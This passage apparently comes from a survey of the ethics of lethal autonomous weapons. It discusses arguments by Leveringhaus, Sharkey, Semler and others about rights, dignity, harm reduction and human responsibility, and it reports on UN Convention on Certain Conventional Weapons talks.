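Leveringhaus (2022) argues in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that combatants have no moral claim against their enemies not to be killed, so programming a machine to kill them violates no right of theirs. Skerker and colleagues can answer that soldiers give up this claim only to certain attackers, which is why a civilian may not shoot them. But the civilian lacks permission because she is not a soldier, however well she understands the value of life, so her case does not show that permission to kill depends on that understanding.

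Leveringhaus also describes a tradition that considers what the target has done rather than who attacks him. Suppose a man is about to murder a prisoner, and a guard dog kills the man first. The dog understands nothing about the value of his life, but he can hardly complain that it wronged him. On this view, he could not complain about a robot either. Skerker and colleagues start from the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have equal permission to kill. They do not defend this doctrine in the paper, so someone who rejects it has little reason to accept their conclusion.

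Other critics of autonomous weapons argue that they offend against human dignity. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, agrees, but does not think they are unique in this, since one could say the same of all killing in war, or of any weapon that causes extreme suffering. She also considers the reply that autonomous weapons are special because they cannot understand or value the lives they take. She does not refute this reply, but advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, because people use the word to mean too many different things.

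A landmine cannot value lives either, so anyone who thinks this inability makes autonomous weapons worse than mines must explain what these weapons decide that a mine does not. Skerker and colleagues face this difficulty. Sharkey prefers to argue from what machines cannot do. She doubts that a robot could realise, as a person might, that some insurgents are burying their dead, or that somebody has forced a child to carry a rifle.

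### Fewer deaths

If machines overcame these limits, they might save lives. Madock thinks minimising harm to people matters more than whether a weapon has reasons, shows respect or can bear responsibility. He imagines countries agreeing to settle a war by sending only machines to fight in an area with no people. He thinks this war would be permissible because nobody would die, but says the main objections to autonomous weapons would still rule it out. His example does not affect the 2020 argument, because machines that attack only other machines violate nobody's right not to be attacked.

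A harder case involves people. Suppose twenty enemy soldiers hold a trench beside a village. Attacking infantry would kill the soldiers and probably shoot nine villagers by mistake. Autonomous weapons would kill the soldiers and only two villagers.

Skerker and colleagues can deny that the machines would cause fewer wrongful deaths, even though it seems obvious that they would. On their account, the soldiers have not given the machines permission to kill them, so all twenty-two deaths would be wrongful, compared with nine if infantry attack. An infantry attack would therefore be better if only wrongful deaths count, although seven more people would die.

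This suggests that the wrongs are not equally serious. The twenty soldiers would die in either attack, and their complaint is about what kills them. It is like the complaint of a patient who agrees to an operation by one surgeon and later learns that a better surgeon did it without asking him. His complaint is real even if the operation went well, but few people would let seven others die to spare him that wrong. Even Sparrow, who wants a ban, writes that only the most hardline would refuse to use an evil weapon no matter how many lives were at stake. He prefers to say that using one is a moral tragedy even if it saves lives.

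The officer may also have a third choice, which is to send remotely piloted robots, as the Ukrainians did in 2025. That might spare most of the villagers and still let a person decide whom to shoot. The case for autonomous weapons is strongest where the enemy can jam the radio link or where a pilot would react too slowly.

### Decisions for human beings

Even a machine that understood why killing is wrong might not be the right one to decide. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, imagines machines that are genuine moral agents but have no experiences. We have no reason to prefer one of two equally good human doctors to make a moral decision. But Semler thinks we do have a reason to prefer a human doctor to an equally good machine, even if the human would decide no better.

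Semler's reason is that some decisions require more than moral agency. Unlike a human being, the machine cannot be wronged and does not feel emotions, though it may have functional equivalents of them. Semler thinks these differences matter in some relationships and for some kinds of responsibility. For example, parents deciding with a doctor whether to stop treating their dying daughter may want someone who can grieve with them and whom they can reproach if they later think the decision was wrong.

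In war, the relationship is usually much weaker, because the infantryman and the man he shoots are strangers. Responsibility is a better reason to want a human being. The dead man's family may want someone who can feel remorse and whom a court can punish. But an officer who answers for sending the machine might be that person, even if he did not choose each target. This reason also does not depend on mortality, since an officer who could never die might still feel remorse.

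Another reason Leveringhaus mentions is that people who leave the final step to a machine can no longer change their minds, as an infantryman can by lowering his rifle at the last moment. This reason applies however well the machine understands what it is doing. But a gunner cannot call back a shell either. Leveringhaus concludes that the inability to change one's mind does not make autonomous weapons morally repugnant, and finds their unpredictability more worrying.

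### Campaigners and the United Nations

Campaigners use a simpler version of the philosophers' claim that machines cannot value life. Sharkey quotes a 2014 report for the campaign group Human Rights Watch, in which Bonnie Docherty wrote that an "inanimate machine" could not truly respect a human life or "comprehend the significance of its loss". Her colleague Steve Goose made the same claim in 2017. Neither quotation gives an argument for Jonas's view that only living things can value anything, though the word "inanimate" might suggest it.

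Political leaders more often say that a human must make the decision. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that could kill without human involvement "morally repugnant" and said international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus replies that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics, and that something can be repugnant without deserving a ban. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Many campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which a government could support without taking a view on what machines understand.

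The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They set up a group of government experts in 2016. By 2018, a ban had the support of 26 states. The group must now draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.
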